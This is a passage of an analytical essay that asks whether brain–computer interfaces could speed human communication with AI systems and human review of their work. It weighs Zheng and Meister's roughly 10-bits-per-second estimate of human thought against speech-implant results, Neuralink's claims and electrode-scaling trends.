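Shannon's estimate is approximate. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter, which would put the typist between 10 and 15 bits per second. But very few people type 120 words a minute. A study of 168,000 volunteers, mentioned in The New York Times, found an average of 51, or little more than 4 bits per second. So 10 bits per second is close to what a skilled person can reach in a practised task, and most people are well below it for most of the day.

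### Taking the hands away

Speech is only slightly faster than typing, so a typist's fingers may not be what holds her back. Guidelines for narrating a presentation recommend about 160 words a minute, or 13 bits per second by the same calculation.

Zheng and Meister used blindfolded speedcubing to separate perceiving from moving. Competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds, of which he spent about 5.5 looking at the cube. A cube has around 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he had to take in 65 bits, at a rate of 65 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 11.8 bits per second. Cubers tend to divide their time about equally between looking and turning. If their hands were the main obstacle, looking would take far less time than turning.

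Cherry also had to remember what he saw, which may have slowed him down. Zheng and Meister compare his result with memory contests in which people retain information for much longer. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds and recalled it about five minutes later. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion took in 17.7 bits per second. Another contestant memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. Having to remember something for minutes instead of seconds doesn't seem to change the rate much.

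However, all of these people were memorising. A reviewer has to understand what she reads, but she can forget most of it as soon as she sees that it is harmless. None of the contests measures how fast someone can make that judgement.

Of Zheng and Meister's examples, the game of Twenty Questions is the closest to pure thought, because it involves no copying, looking or memorising. A good guesser can identify what the other player is thinking of with 20 yes-or-no questions. The other player must therefore have chosen from about a million things (2²⁰) in the few seconds allowed, which suggests a rate of 10 bits per second or less. But this is also the least precise example, because nobody times how long the thought takes. If the player thought of a giraffe in half a second, the rate would be 40 bits per second.

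Their main results are:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
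| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects in a brief display | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

### How firm the number is

The last three rows are several times higher than 10. For speech, the main reason is how researchers estimated the entropy. The figure of 39 comes from a 2019 study of recordings in 17 languages, which multiplied the rate of speech by the information each unit of speech carries. The study accounted for less of the predictability of language than Shannon did, and Zheng and Meister note that, according to its methods section, the true rate is lower. At the one bit per character they assume for typing, speech comes out at 13. A comparison has to estimate entropy the same way for speech and typing, so a critic who wants to count speech as 39 would have to raise the typist's figure to something like 30.

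Reading is a better reason to doubt that the brain alone sets the limit, because its speed, like that of typing, is measured here at one bit per character. Readers fix their eyes on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in 7 to 9 letters each time. That gives 28 to 45 letters per second, or about 340 to 540 words a minute, which is fast reading. But even at an ordinary 240 words a minute, people take in 20 bits per second, twice the output of an expert typist. So the hands and voice do seem to slow people down somewhat, as Musk says. If people could produce words as fast as they read them, they might communicate two to four times as fast as a very good typist. That is probably optimistic, because composing a sentence is harder than understanding one, and the typist in the calculation is only copying.

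Speed readers can reach about 700 words a minute, but they understand less. That may be because their eyes skip words or because their brains can't keep up, and a better connection would help only in the first case.

The figure for recognising objects comes from a 1956 experiment in which 50 people saw 16 drawings for half a second. Most of them could name two, and nobody named more than three. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, it carries about 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. But people can go on processing a picture after it disappears, so dividing by the display time alone probably overstates their speed.

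Reaction times offer a separate check. In experiments from the early 1950s, people pressed a key to show which of several lamps had flashed. Their reactions slowed steadily as the number of bits in the choice rose, and the researchers calculated a rate of about 5 bits per second. *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) measured people's responses to sequences of stimuli and found that each additional bit added only 32 milliseconds, which would correspond to about 31 bits per second.

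However, the 32 milliseconds come on top of the time people need to respond at all. Someone who takes half a second over a two-bit choice still manages only 4 bits per second, however little time each extra bit adds. Some of that basic delay is the time signals take to travel from the eye to the brain and from the brain to the muscles. A direct connection might reduce this latency even if the brain made its choices no faster.

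Zheng and Meister consider many of their figures reliable only to within a factor of two. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* reports a range of about 5 to 20 bits per second. On a generous reading of the whole table, the limit might be 50. A reviewer working at 50 bits per second rather than 10 could get through several times as much work, but Musk's prediction of a megabit per second is still 20,000 times higher than 50.

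### A billion bits in, one thought at a time

The eyes take in information much faster than people use it in their behavior. The retina has about 6 million cones, the cells used for daylight and color vision. Each can signal roughly 100 different levels of light and change its signal about 20 times a second, so its capacity is about 270 bits per second. Together, the cones of one eye can carry about 1.6 billion bits per second, of which the optic nerve passes on at most about 100 million. Zheng and Meister round the input from the senses to a billion bits per second, 100 million times what people use in their behavior.

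That ratio exaggerates how much the brain wastes. The billion bits per second is what the cells could transmit, including the grain of the typist's paper and the colour of her desk, while the ten bits per second counts only what affects her typing. Musk's comparison of a person's choices with everything that passes between two computers has the same mismatch. Still, the eyes clearly deliver far more than the person uses, so a wider input to the brain would add to an existing surplus.

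People feel as if they use all the information their eyes take in. A scene looks sharp and colourful everywhere only because people can point their eyes at any part of it and find detail there. They can recognise only a few letters on either side of the centre of their gaze.

Beyond the senses, the brain seems to handle tasks one at a time. If two signals arrive in quick succession and each needs a response, people delay the second response until they have dealt with the first. Psychologists call this the psychological refractory period. *Artificial Stupidity* lists it with two related bottlenecks, which limit what people can consciously perceive and how much they can hold in visual memory. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have an enormous advantage.

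Suppose the engineer reading an AI agent's changes received a second record directly in her brain. A faster connection could reduce the time she waits for material, but if people judge changes as they consider chess moves, one at a time, she would still have to judge the two records in turn.

People can do some things at once. In *Concurrent control of natural and robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded brain-computer interface*, participants balanced balls with both hands while using a brain–computer interface, and the interface made no significant difference to how well they balanced them. But the researchers chose a continuous movement because it involves little planning of separate actions. Reviewing software mostly involves separate decisions, so the study is at best weak evidence that an interface could let someone review two things at the same time.

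Nobody knows why thought is serial, but a lack of neurons doesn't explain it. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce simple decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of the brain's cortex. Zheng and Meister suggest that thought is serial because early nervous systems evolved to steer a body towards food, and a body can only go one way at a time. They also suggest that the billions of neurons behind human decisions may serve mainly to switch among thousands of small tasks, but they call this idea very speculative.

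Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Zheng and Meister thank in their acknowledgments, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit on conscious thought. Nobody has located the bottleneck, so researchers can't rule out a device that gets around it, but engineers also don't know what such a device would have to connect to.

### The "Musk illusion"

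Many people feel that they think much more than they can say. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". They say it arises because, in any second, a person could turn to any of about 1,000 thoughts or actions. All of them seem available at once, much as the whole visual scene seems sharp, but the person can pursue only one.

In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, whatever implant he used. They say he could just use a telephone, because telephones were designed to match the rate of human speech, which already matches the speed of thought.

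The illusion explains why people might feel faster than they are, but the evidence that they are slow has to come from the measurements. The comparison with a telephone also understates what people can do without surgery. By Zheng and Meister's figures, people read two or three times as fast as they listen, so someone who dictates to an AI and reads its replies already has a better connection than a telephone call.

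Zheng and Meister looked for people who exceed the limit. In 1970 researchers reported that one woman could memorise a pattern of 10,000 random dots in two minutes and mentally combine it with another pattern seen on a different day. That would require nearly 100 bits per second. No supporting reports have appeared since, and people with such a memory ought to win every memory contest. An artist famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter ride stays within the limit. Even if he had correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in only about 4 bits per second over a 45-minute flight.

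They don't expect people to catch up with machines. Once the last human drivers retire, they write, engineers can redesign the roads for machines that think at thousands of bits per second, and people should stay off them just as snails should stay off highways. Musk fears a similar outcome, in which people have no part in what AI does.

### Bodies, experience and agency

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that Zheng and Meister leave out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told The New York Times that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and J. A. Pruszynski later published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025).

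But Sauerbrei also told the newspaper that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Checking an AI's work is a conscious task. The brain may well use thousands of bits per second to keep an engineer upright, but she can't use that capacity to judge whether a change to a program is safe.

Zheng and Meister do consider unconscious learning. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains partly rewired themselves as a result. The kittens saw lines at angles spanning only about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning that difference takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good answer to the idea that the brain stores vast amounts of detail without a person's knowledge, but it doesn't answer Sauerbrei, since adjusting to the world over weeks is very different from catching oneself during a fall.

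In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, accepts that people may make decisions at only tens of bits per second. He concludes that if Zheng and Meister are right, the mind holds back the body and thinking is the best candidate for replacement, a conclusion that is awkward for Musk.

Angle objects that people want more from a connection than to get a task done. He imagines a fairground game in which a screen shows a cat or a dog and the player throws a basketball into the left or right hoop to match, a decision that carries one bit. A camera, a voice announcing "cat" and a robot arm could let a blind and paralysed person play, but most of the fun would be gone. Zheng and Meister had suggested that a device for blind people could describe the scene in words, since people extract so little information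 from it anyway. Angle agrees that a spoken description is probably more useful than an implant that produces 100 flashes of light, but says that people who have lost their sight want to see again. People also want agency, the sense that they are acting themselves, and they partly lose it if an AI moves a robotic limb for them.

His company promotes the idea that patients need implants with a high data rate, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. His point about experience doesn't depend on that interest, and is a good reason to build better implants for patients. It has little to do with oversight, though it might matter for the usefulness aim if people wanted a connection so they could enjoy taking part in what AI does. Even then, enjoying the work wouldn't mean they were needed for it.

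Angle also calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. He assumes 14 groups of joints, 10 positions for each and 10 measurements a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465. This is a different quantity from Zheng and Meister's because it treats every combination of positions as equally likely and counts movements whether or not they affect what the person is trying to do, so a typist's idle shoulder movements would count as information.

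*Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, an unsigned article from the company Paradromics, argues that a pianist must far exceed 10 bits per second because they read music, shape the performance, listen and work the pedals all at once. It gives no calculation. Sight-reading a difficult piece would be a good test because the choices can be counted from the score, but practice turns many of those choices into a few familiar patterns.

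### What counts as the user's message

Implants with thousands of electrodes can still be useful even if Zheng and Meister's argument is right, because a decoder may need recordings from a great many neurons to work out one simple choice. Angle explains this with the example of a speed camera. The police need only a few dozen bits to send a number plate to the billing office, but they need a detailed photograph to read the plate.

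Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a preprint by a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, develops this into a general account. It separates interface capacity from two other quantities that people often run together with it as "bandwidth":

- decodable states, the patterns of brain activity that the software can tell apart
- confirmed expression, what the user has selected and authorised as their own message

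Increasing one of the three doesn't increase the others by the same factor. Extra electrodes help a decoder make fewer mistakes, which is valuable to someone who can't speak. But once the decoder nearly always identifies the user's intended word, doubling the electrodes again adds almost nothing to what the user says. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first and much smaller ones later.

Another problem with decoding more brain states is that many of them aren't things the user wants to say. A word may be active in the brain because the person is reading it, imagining it, holding it back or considering it along with several others. People also prepare actions and then cancel them. Jiang argues that a decoded word counts as the person's own statement only if the person recognises and authorises it. Law and ordinary conversation depend on this, since people are held responsible for what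 they chose to say, not for everything they thought.

Suppose the engineer sees a suspicious line in an AI agent's change, thinks "reject", and two seconds later notices that another line makes it safe. If a decoder sent her first reaction, it would quickly give an order she didn't mean. Waiting for her decision would avoid this, but the decoder would then be only as fast as she is. An emergency stop might still be worth sending at the first sign of alarm, because a mistaken stop usually does little harm. But reviewers mostly give approvals, which aren't worth sending before the reviewer has decided.

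Prediction can make confirmation quicker. The system could draft eight possible objections from her brain activity and let her pick one. The message might run to 100 words, but her choice would supply only three bits of information. The rest would come from what the decoder picked up and what the AI guessed. Jiang accepts that prediction can bring real gains in communication. But an AI can also show eight drafts on a screen, and she could choose one without an implant.

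Jiang also doubts that the brain forms intentions much faster than the body can express them. Mammals' brains differ in size by a factor of several thousand, yet their main rhythms are remarkably similar. One possible reason, which Jiang takes from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, is that muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals and the brain has to match their timing. For a brain that evolved to control a body, planning thousands of times faster than the body could move would have had little benefit. This makes such fast planning less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people can do many things, such as calculus, that evolution did not directly select for.

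The preprint contains no new measurements and only partly covers input to the brain. Jiang argues convincingly that nobody could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because it depends on the particular hands, muscles and senses of the person who learned it. But the preprint sets aside whether a device could write facts or concepts directly into the brain, and those are what a reviewer needs most. If a device could make the engineer know a program without reading it, she could skip much of her work. Jiang's argument about skills and Zheng and Meister's table don't rule out such a device, but they give no reason to expect one.

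### An hour of review

How much time a better connection would save depends on how a reviewer spends her hours. In an invented example, the engineer takes an hour to review a large change. She reads for 25 minutes, thinks for 25 and spends 10 typing 400 words of comments, at 40 words a minute. The table compares this with dictating the comments at 160 words a minute, with a perfect link that sends them instantly, and with a perfect link that also delivers the material instantly.

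| Minutes | Typing | Dictating | Perfect output | Perfect output and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Thinking | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Giving comments | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 52.5 | 50 | 25 |

A perfect output link saves 10 minutes, and a microphone saves 7.5 of those. She would need more than the 25 minutes in the last column, because that figure assumes that reading only gets text into her head. She also works out what the program does as she reads, and she would still have to do that after the text arrived. Even at 25 minutes, she would review only 2.4 times as much as before. At the software company whose reviewers each came to face twice as many changes, that gain would have done little more than keep up with the increase so far.

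The result is more favourable to Musk if she is telling an AI what she wants. Suppose she reads for 5 minutes, thinks for 15 and types a 1,600-word specification in 40. A perfect output link would cut the hour to 20 minutes, and dictation would cut it to 30. The threefold gain would be worth having, though dictation provides much of it without an implant. The gain would be smaller for most people, because they work out some of what they want while writing, and a faster link wouldn't save that time.

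Thinking time is fixed in these examples, but it might not be in reality. Almost all of Zheng and Meister's rates come from people who moved, spoke or memorised something to report later. If thoughts run much faster than people can report them, these rates would not reflect it. Jiang says that the size of any such inner stream "remains an empirical question". The second premise, that the limit lies in the connection and not in the brain, depends on that stream being large. The best evidence so far that people think faster than they can report is that they read faster than they type or talk, which suggests a gain of perhaps two to four times.

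Implants could directly test where the limit lies. Researchers would give someone a task with checkable answers and see whether that person chooses correct answers through the implant much faster than anyone can by hand or voice. They would have to subtract whatever the decoder could have predicted without the brain signals, since a program that finishes people's sentences can produce a lot of text from very few choices. If a user kept up 100 bits per second on such a test, that would show that the limit of 10 comes mostly from the body.

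## What brain–computer interfaces can do, and how fast they improve

The fastest speech implants produce about 6 bits per second. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that one participant in its speech trial had reached 75 words a minute, which is 6.25 bits per second at five characters a word and one bit per character. This is a large gain for someone who cannot speak, but a skilled typist reaches 10 bits per second. The third premise requires an implant that gives people a better connection to AI than they already have, and does so in time.

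### From attempted speech to text

The best-documented speech implant belongs to a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he has used it at home for nearly two years. In 2023 surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes each in his speech motor cortex, the area that directs the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. This area still issues commands when he tries to talk, but only people who know him well can understand the sounds he makes.

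Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second. Software counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold, and also measures the strength of the signal at the frequencies where spikes occur. This gives two numbers for each electrode, or 512 in all, every 20 milliseconds.

A neural network uses these numbers to estimate which phonemes, the sounds that make up words, he is trying to produce. Every 80 milliseconds it assigns a probability to each of 39 English phonemes and to silence. A language model then looks for the sequence of words, from a vocabulary of 125,000, that best fits both the phonemes and ordinary English. The words appear on a screen as he tries to speak. When he stops, a larger language model compares the likeliest versions of the whole sentence and picks one.

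He can then correct the sentence by looking at buttons on the screen while an eye tracker follows his gaze. He also rates its accuracy. The software can read the sentence aloud in a voice that resembles his own from before the illness. The decoder trains on the sentences he confirms, so it keeps adapting as the signals slowly change.

One man's brain–computer interface has 256 electrodes that take nearly 8 million measurements a second. He uses it to talk at 56 words a minute, which is less than 5 bits per second. The interface uses nearly all the data to work out which of a few dozen sounds he is trying to make.

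Much of a speech implant's accuracy comes from its language model. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review of speech implants, reports that in a 2023 study the network got about 20 per cent of phonemes wrong. If such errors were independent, a four-phoneme word would be right only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41 per cent of the time. With the language model's help, about 76 per cent of words were correct. The decoder in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, 2026) uses no language model, and it got 23.8 per cent of characters wrong.

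The review warns that language models can also pull the output towards probable text and away from what the user meant. This matters for oversight because an instruction to an AI system is most valuable when the system would not have guessed it, and those are the instructions a language model is most likely to change into something ordinary.

The man's words appear on the screen within about a quarter of a second, but he has to wait a median of 1.8 seconds after he stops for the final version of the sentence, and 5.2 seconds if it has 20 words or more. The language model accounts for most of that wait. Decoders that skip text can be much faster. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* describes one that turns brain signals directly into a synthetic voice with a delay of under 10 milliseconds, so that the user hears himself as he speaks.

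### Five years of results

Implant users used to type by steering a cursor to letters on a screen. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian et al., 2017) reported that the fastest of its three participants typed 39 correct characters a minute, about 8 words. In 2021 a man with a spinal cord injury reached 90 characters a minute by imagining writing by hand instead. Of those characters, 94 per cent were right before autocorrection and over 99 per cent after it, according to *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*.

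Decoding speech brought the next jump in speed. In 2023, a woman with ALS reached 62 words a minute, more than three times the previous record for an implant (Brown University, 2023). The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that a woman left unable to speak by a stroke reached a median of 78 words a minute the same year, but a quarter of the words were wrong. Decoding attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard is slower but more accurate, at 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

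The table converts these results to bits per second at one bit per character, as Zheng and Meister do for typing.

| Method | Words a minute | Errors | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor on a screen keyboard (2017) | 8 | counts correct letters only | 0.7 |
| Imagined handwriting (2021) | 18 | 6% of letters | 1.5 |
| Attempted speech (2023) | 62 | 24% of words | 5.2 |
| Attempted speech, second participant (2023) | 78 | 25% of words | 6.5 |
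| Attempted speech, man with ALS (2024) | 32 | 2.5% of words | 2.7 |
| Attempted finger typing | 22 | 1.6% of words | 1.8 |
| The same man with ALS, at home (2026) | 56 | 8% of sentences mostly wrong | 4.7 |
| Neuralink participant (2026) | 75 | 5.8% of words | 6.3 |
| *Expert typist, for comparison* | 120 | | 10 |
| *Ordinary speech, for comparison* | 160 | | 13 |

In their survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) chose not to pool scores like these because participants, tasks and equipment differ so much between studies. Most of the speeds were measured while people repeated sentences shown on a screen, whereas the man at home was mostly saying what he wanted. The last column also leaves out errors, which makes the 2023 results look better than they were.

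Speed has hardly changed since 2023, probably because a decoder of attempted speech can't finish a word before the user has tried to say it. Accuracy has improved a great deal, which matters more to the people who depend on these devices. The man with ALS went from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute with the same electrodes when he stopped trying to make sounds and only moved his face, which tired him less. In tests with given sentences, the faster method got 96.5 per cent of words right, compared with over 99 per cent for the slower one.

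His everyday results were more mixed. Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53 per cent completely correct, corrected another 13 per cent himself, and rated 26 per cent mostly correct, meaning that roughly two thirds of the words were right. One mostly correct sentence read "very decision because you will see so many jokes". But his alternatives were a trained interpreter or a head-controlled mouse, and each gave him fewer than 7 words a minute. Using the implant, he has kept a full-time job.

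### Neuralink's claim

Neuralink published its figure of 75 words a minute in a post on X, and no independent researchers have reviewed it. *«Телепатия»* (2026), a Russian technology news item, reports that the participant reached that speed in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The company called the speed comparable to ordinary conversation, but people normally talk about twice as fast.

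Two days later Musk wrote that output bandwidth would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" in a few years, as El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reported. The company's target for its speech trial is lower, at 140 words a minute, or less than 12 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Reaching it would bring users close to the speed of ordinary speech but not above it.

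To get past that, an implant would have to pick up sentences that people form faster than they can say them. A TechYes article on speech implants quotes the view that it is a "false assumption" that engineers will decode the brain faster than the body can express itself. Decoders of inner speech could test this, because the user doesn't move. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes four people who only had to think a sentence for it to appear on a screen, again with a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

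Neuralink has tried something similar with Kenneth Shock, the second participant in its speech trial. He first spoke sentences aloud, then mouthed them silently, then only imagined them, according to Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026). *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) adds that the implant doesn't pick up stray thoughts or memories, because the user has to deliberately try to say something, and that the accuracy of inner-speech decoding is still unstable. The demonstrations show that people can communicate without moving, but don't yet suggest that people can do so faster than they talk.

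### Bits per second on a grid

Neuralink also reports results that look much better. According to Tesla North, people without a disability use a computer mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, and a participant named Nick exceeded 10 within his first week. His rate isn't directly comparable to an expert typist's similar rate, because the two measure different things.

They come from a game in which one square of a grid lights up and the user moves the cursor to it and clicks. Pandarinath and colleagues calculate the score, which they call achieved bitrate, as:

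B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − incorrect selections) / time

N is the number of squares. Each mistake cancels one correct selection, because deleting a wrong letter takes another keystroke. With eight squares and one net correct selection per second, the score is log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits per second.

The formula treats every square as equally likely, which is true in the game, but language is far more predictable. The fastest participant in that study scored 3.7 bits per second on a grid of 36 squares, or about 43 net correct selections a minute. He typed English with the same implant at almost the same pace, 39 characters a minute. At one bit per character, that is only 0.65 bits per second, less than a fifth of his score on the grid.

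A finer grid also raises the score if the user can still hit the squares. On a grid of 900 squares, one hit per second comes to 9.8 bits per second. Using a brain–computer interface, the man with ALS scored 2.90 bits per second on a grid of 196 small squares and 1.67 on one with 36 large squares. With an eye tracker, which needs no surgery, he did better on the large squares, scoring 2.59 on them and 0.80 on the small ones.

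In the game, the computer chooses the target, so the score reflects how precisely someone can steer and is a poor measure of how fast they can decide.

Paradromics, Angle's implant company, claims more than 200 bits per second from a device with 421 electrodes in pre-clinical tests. The animals heard sounds, and software worked out from their brain activity which sounds had been playing. This is good evidence that the device can record a lot of detail, which is useful for decoding speech. But the experimenters chose the sounds, so the result doesn't measure how quickly an animal or a person could send a message of their own. Paradromics fairly criticizes its competitors' words-per-minute figures, which can hide long delays because some decoders look back over a long block of recorded data before they produce any text.

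### Giving tasks to Grok

In late October 2026 Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a participant with ALS and connected his implant to Grok, the AI system made by Musk's company xAI. He could imagine saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok would take control of his computer and carry it out, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). The software also detected when he was trying to speak. Until then, someone had to press a button to start and stop the decoding.

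This is a direct connection between a person and an AI agent, and probably the closest thing so far to what Musk has been describing since 2017. The implant transmitted an ordinary spoken request. If he used 20 words, they carried about 100 bits and took 16 seconds at 75 words a minute. Grok then did the rest, such as opening programs and clicking on things, and he had to follow it on the screen like anyone else, since current speech implants send nothing back to the brain. A person who can talk could give the same agent the same request through a microphone in about half the time.

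Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink tested the prototype with only one participant and has not published its speed, accuracy or reliability. Those figures would be hard to interpret, because an AI that fills in most of a message makes even a slow connection look fast. An earlier Neuralink participant, Bradford Smith, used Grok to help write his replies on X in 2025. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* quotes the neurologist Eran Klein, who sees a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

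The prototype is at least some progress for people who want to tell an AI system what to do, but it doesn't help a reviewer who needs to know what the system has done.

### Getting information into the brain

The most successful device for putting information into the nervous system is the cochlear implant, which restores hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve. It has about 20 electrodes, and many users can follow a conversation at the rate of ordinary speech, roughly 13 bits per second. But the implant delivers sound to the start of the brain's normal hearing pathway, so users understand speech at normal listening speed.

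Stimulating the brain itself has achieved much less. Beauchamp and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision in Sighted and Blind Humans*, used electrodes on the visual cortex to trace simple shapes such as letters, much as one might draw a letter on someone's palm. Blind participants recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. Someone reading English text at that rate would take in about 1.4 bits per second, assuming one bit per letter, compared with about 20 for ordinary reading. This estimate is optimistic because the participants only had to tell a small set of shapes apart.

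One problem is that current from an electrode spreads to all the neurons around it, including many unrelated to the intended message. More and smaller electrodes would help. A harder problem is that researchers don't know what pattern of activity would make someone know a fact, though they know roughly where to stimulate to produce a flash of light or a touch on a finger. A device that let an engineer understand a program without reading it would need that pattern. An implant would have to help her most with taking in information, and that is where implants are furthest behind the senses.

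### People who can already talk

Everyone in the speech studies has a severe disability, and the benefit to them is clear. The same device would not be worth it for a healthy person, who would undergo brain surgery to communicate at half the speed of their own voice. Less invasive interfaces reduce the medical risk, but so far they also carry less information.

Two companies avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. Synchron threads a device through the blood vessels to a spot next to the motor cortex, and Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the surface of the brain. According to РБК-Україна's *Прорив від Neuralink*, Synchron's approach is safer but mostly limits users to clicks and simple choices.

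Recording from outside the head avoids surgery. *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) decodes words from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which uses a large scanner to measure the brain's tiny magnetic fields. Yang and Duan, who work for a company in this business, report that the correct word is among the system's ten highest-ranked words 64 per cent of the time, nearly 17 percentage points better than the previous best. This is still far from producing usable sentences.

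Some earlier progress in this area may also have been less impressive than it seemed. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) shows that decoders can appear to read words when they are picking up how long the words last. The study gets better results by combining several recordings of the brain's response to the same word, because each recording is so noisy. But a user who had to think every word five times would communicate at a fifth of the speed.

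Merge Labs, the company Altman co-founded, wants to avoid this trade-off. When it introduced itself in January 2026, it said it would connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and send signals in and out with methods such as ultrasound, without placing implants in brain tissue. If this worked, healthy people might have a reason to use it. But Merge Labs presented it as a long-term research programme and gave no information rate. Ultrasound can already image brain activity, but it does so by detecting changes in blood flow that take seconds, while a phoneme lasts about a tenth of a second. Yang and colleagues' survey includes such imaging only for finding language areas and for feasibility studies, because nobody has yet established that it can recover what someone is saying. Molecules that detect neurons' activity more directly might be faster, but they would first have to get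 into a healthy person's brain safely.

### How quickly electrodes multiply

*How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found, from studies going back to the 1950s, that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. At that pace, going from a thousand neurons to a million takes ten doublings, or about 74 years.

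Newer methods have done much better than this in animals. In 2021, Demas and colleagues recorded the activity of about a million neurons in a mouse's brain. Their microscope requires a window in the skull and neurons that glow when active, usually because of genetic modification. It also captured the full million only about twice a second, which is too slow to follow speech. We therefore can't tell much from a record in mice about when people will get such a device.

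Neuralink has announced a much steeper increase for people. At a June 2025 presentation, described in Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (2025), the company said it planned to put 3,000 electrodes in each implant in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028. Its current implant, the N1, has 1,024, so the plan means doubling the number about every nine months. At the same presentation, users moved robotic arms and played shooting games with their implants.

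The schedule deserves some scepticism. In 2019 Neuralink presented a design with more than 3,000 electrodes, but the N1 that it began implanting in people in 2024 had a third as many. The company's speech trial was still using the N1 in autumn 2026. In 2019 Neuralink also hoped to operate on its first patient by the end of 2020, but US regulators did not approve human trials until May 2023, according to Fortune (2025), and the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had his operation eight months later. In 2017 Musk told Wait But Why that people without disabilities might be able to use such a device in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027.

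More electrodes also don't make a user proportionally faster. Neuralink's participant has four times as many as the man with ALS in the study by Card and colleagues, but talks only a third faster. In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation, many of the threads that carry his implant's electrodes slipped out of his brain, about 85 per cent of them according to The Wall Street Journal, and his cursor slowed. Neuralink then changed its software, and his score on the grid rose above its level before the loss, eventually reaching 8 bits per second.

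### Surgery, durability and approval

A useful implant has to last, because each replacement means another operation. Inserting electrodes injures some tissue, and the brain tends to form scars around them, which can weaken the signal. But more than 90 per cent of the electrodes in each of the four grids that Card and colleagues studied were still picking up spikes after 19 months. The man's system also had drawbacks that a healthy user would be unlikely to accept, such as wires passing through the skin, 20 minutes of setup each day and a cart of computers that kept him at home. Neuralink's implant is wireless and sits under the scalp, which solves most of these problems.

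Less is known about the safety of Neuralink's implant. The company had 21 participants by January 2026, according to Tesla North. After surgeons changed the procedure, the second participant did not lose electrode threads as Arbaugh, the first, had. But Neuralink has not published detailed data on complications for the others, according to the technology site Live in the Future.

Live in the Future also estimates that US approval usually takes five to eight years from the first human study of such a device. Counting from Arbaugh's operation, approval for patients would come between 2029 and 2032. China has already approved an implant that lets paralysed people control a robotic glove. Approval for healthy people is likely to take longer, because regulators weigh a device's risks against its benefits, and healthy people would gain little from current devices.

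The usefulness aim would also require a very large number of operations. Arbaugh's operation took two hours. If 100 surgical robots each did four operations every day, they would take almost seven years to operate on a million people.

### Against the pace of AI

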